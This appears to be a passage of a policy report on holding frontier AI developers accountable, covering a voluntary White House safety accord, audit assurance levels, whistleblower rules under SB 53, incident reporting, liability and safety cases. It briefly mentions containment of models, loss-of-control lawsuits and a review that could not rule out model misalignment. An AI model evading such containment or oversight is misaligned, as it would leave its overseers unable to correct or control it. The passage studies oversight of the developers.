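Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted outside review by taking part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a company that volunteers for review can also decline it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

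### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

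| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

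The companies hire their own auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In January it should be fairly easy to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but much harder to find out what the auditor is allowed to examine or whether the company can end the contract after a bad report.

The accord's way of choosing auditors is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. The timetable is also a problem, because the companies hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor may confirm only that the company has met a very low one.

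Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a requirement to use accredited auditors, but Gujarat's results support her concern. Auditors there needed a certificate from the regulator, but many filed false readings until someone began re-checking their work.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. A binding version could copy the Gujarat rules by charging every developer a fee, paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random. The fee would be a minor obstacle for companies of this size, but finding enough independent experts would be harder. A random draw from three qualified firms gives little protection if two of them hope to sell the developer other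 services.

### How much an audit can promise

Illinois, where yearly audits begin in 2028, also has developers hire their own auditors. Those auditors could catch a hidden departure from a developer's published plan, but they would have little to check if the plan were vague.

The word "audit" can also describe very different amounts of work. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, in which they report finding no sign of a problem, from reasonable assurance, in which they collect enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. A reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance will trust the company too much, as buyers could have when they relied on social audits of the Rana Plaza factories.

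Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI, with four "AI Assurance Levels", in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. On such a scale, reading a company's internal report would count as fairly light assurance, and working inside the company for months would count as stronger assurance.

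Higher-level audits can find better-hidden failures. An auditor who sees only documents can find a missing test, while one with continuous access to the logs might find that somebody had edited them. But the second auditor costs more and learns more of the company's secrets, a problem that also limited weapons inspections. Labels also give companies an incentive to buy the cheapest level and advertise that they are "independently audited". A law that requires audits should therefore specify the level and require auditors to publish what they did not examine.

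### People who already know

Employees often know about a failure before any auditor arrives. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17 percent of the cases to light, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

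Employees did better than the SEC at exposing fraud, although it was not their job and they often suffered for it. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Rewards seem to help. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government share the money it recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

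SB 53 protects some employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

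Critics object that the law covers too few people. Its special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices an open connection in a test environment may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed she was reporting something illegal, but the open connection may be dangerous without being illegal.

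SB 53's protections also leave out contractors, whom an earlier draft covered, although contractors can be well placed to notice a failure. The Next Web found in Anthropic's August report that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months ending in April 2026. A contractor who received an answer that the filters should have blocked would have had evidence that the public could not see.

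SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward either. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A 30 percent award under SB 53 would be at most $300,000 per violation. A senior researcher might earn more than that in a year and hold equity worth far more, so such an award would persuade few people to report unless the fines were larger.

Whistleblowers cost the state little, though it still has to investigate their mistaken reports. They can report only failures that somebody has noticed, but these include deliberate concealment that would fool an auditor. An internal reporting channel can also become a web form that staff don't trust. An anonymous survey asking employees whether they would use the channel would help show whether that had happened.

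### Incidents that hurt nobody

A developer can learn a lot from a failure that hurts nobody, but SB 53 requires a report of such a failure only in narrow circumstances. In aviation, by contrast, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 through which American pilots and other staff report near misses and mistakes. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not punish it.

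A similar offer to AI developers would weaken their incentive to stay silent, which is a concern after California used OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion. The offer would need limits, because a company with poor containment could otherwise escape responsibility for repeated failures by reporting each one. The state could waive only its own fine, so that victims could still sue, and only for prompt and complete reports of unintentional failures.

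METR's president, Chris Painter, told U.S. senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure about its filters shows that regular reporting can reveal a failure that has no identified victim.

Incident reports cover only failures that a company has detected, and they depend on its logs. An auditor could pick 50 security alerts from the logs at random and check whether the company had investigated each one and reported those that qualified. Without such checks, a company might report nothing, or it might send thousands of trivial alerts and leave officials to find the serious one.

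### What a lawsuit can bring out

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents it would never have published. In American courts, each side can demand relevant records from the other and question its staff under oath. But someone usually has to be harmed first, so lawsuits come too late to prevent the first accident. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in November that AI companies were facing new lawsuits over loss of control.

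The liability rule determines how much of a hidden failure a victim has to prove. Under negligence, she must show that the developer took too little care, which again raises the question of what "adequate" containment means. Strict liability requires her to show only that the developer's system caused her harm, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. It also gives the developer, which knows most about the safeguards, a reason to improve them.

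Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Lawmakers could require insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect the company. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s. An insurer has to pay if a stuck valve causes an explosion, whereas an auditor who misses the valve may still collect the same fee. AI insurers would have few past disasters to base prices on, and they might settle for a questionnaire instead of inspecting.

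Fear of lawsuits can also discourage people from writing things down. A law can counter this by requiring developers to keep logs and letting a court presume that a missing log would have counted against the developer.

### Making the developer show that a model is safe

In most of the cases so far, such as OSHA's against the Ohio refinery, the government had to prove that something was unsafe. Lawmakers can reverse this burden. An American drug company must show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. If it sells the drug without approval, the government doesn't have to prove that the drug harmed anyone.

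Britain applied a similar idea to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they have identified and controlled the major hazards. They cannot operate an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case.

For AI, a law could forbid a developer to use a model above a certain capability, even internally, until it had filed a safety case. A regulator could then spot a missing filing as easily as the SEC spots a missing annual report, if it knew which models existed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. A customer would not have known to ask for its safety case. Developers would therefore have to register large training runs before starting them, and the regulator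 could check the register against records from the data centres that supply the computing.

Anthropic had already made a voluntary promise of this kind. When it published a trial risk report in 2025, its policy was that once a model passed a capability threshold, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with misalignment risks. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised a later version of the policy for dropping the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company can rewrite a voluntary burden of proof when it becomes hard to meet, which is a good reason to put one in law.

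Reversing the burden of proof covers more cases than the other methods, because a lack of evidence either way can count against the developer. But regulators must then decide how much proof is enough. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, so a rule that demanded confidence might have stopped the company from using its best models. If those models were safe, their users would have lost the benefits with no gain in safety. A rule that required only a plausible argument would have let almost any well-written report through. The cost of preparing a case would also be harder for small developers to bear, although a high capability threshold would exempt most of them.

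A safety case can become mere paperwork, just as an audit can. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and an outside firm had advised on it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

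A developer whose models have not yet caused a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption. To guard against this, a regulator could ask for evidence that could contradict the developer's argument, such as complete test logs, a record of every failed safeguard and the exact version of the model tested. An official could immediately see if any of these were missing. Auditors whom the developer did not choose could then rerun a random sample of the tests and try to break the containment.
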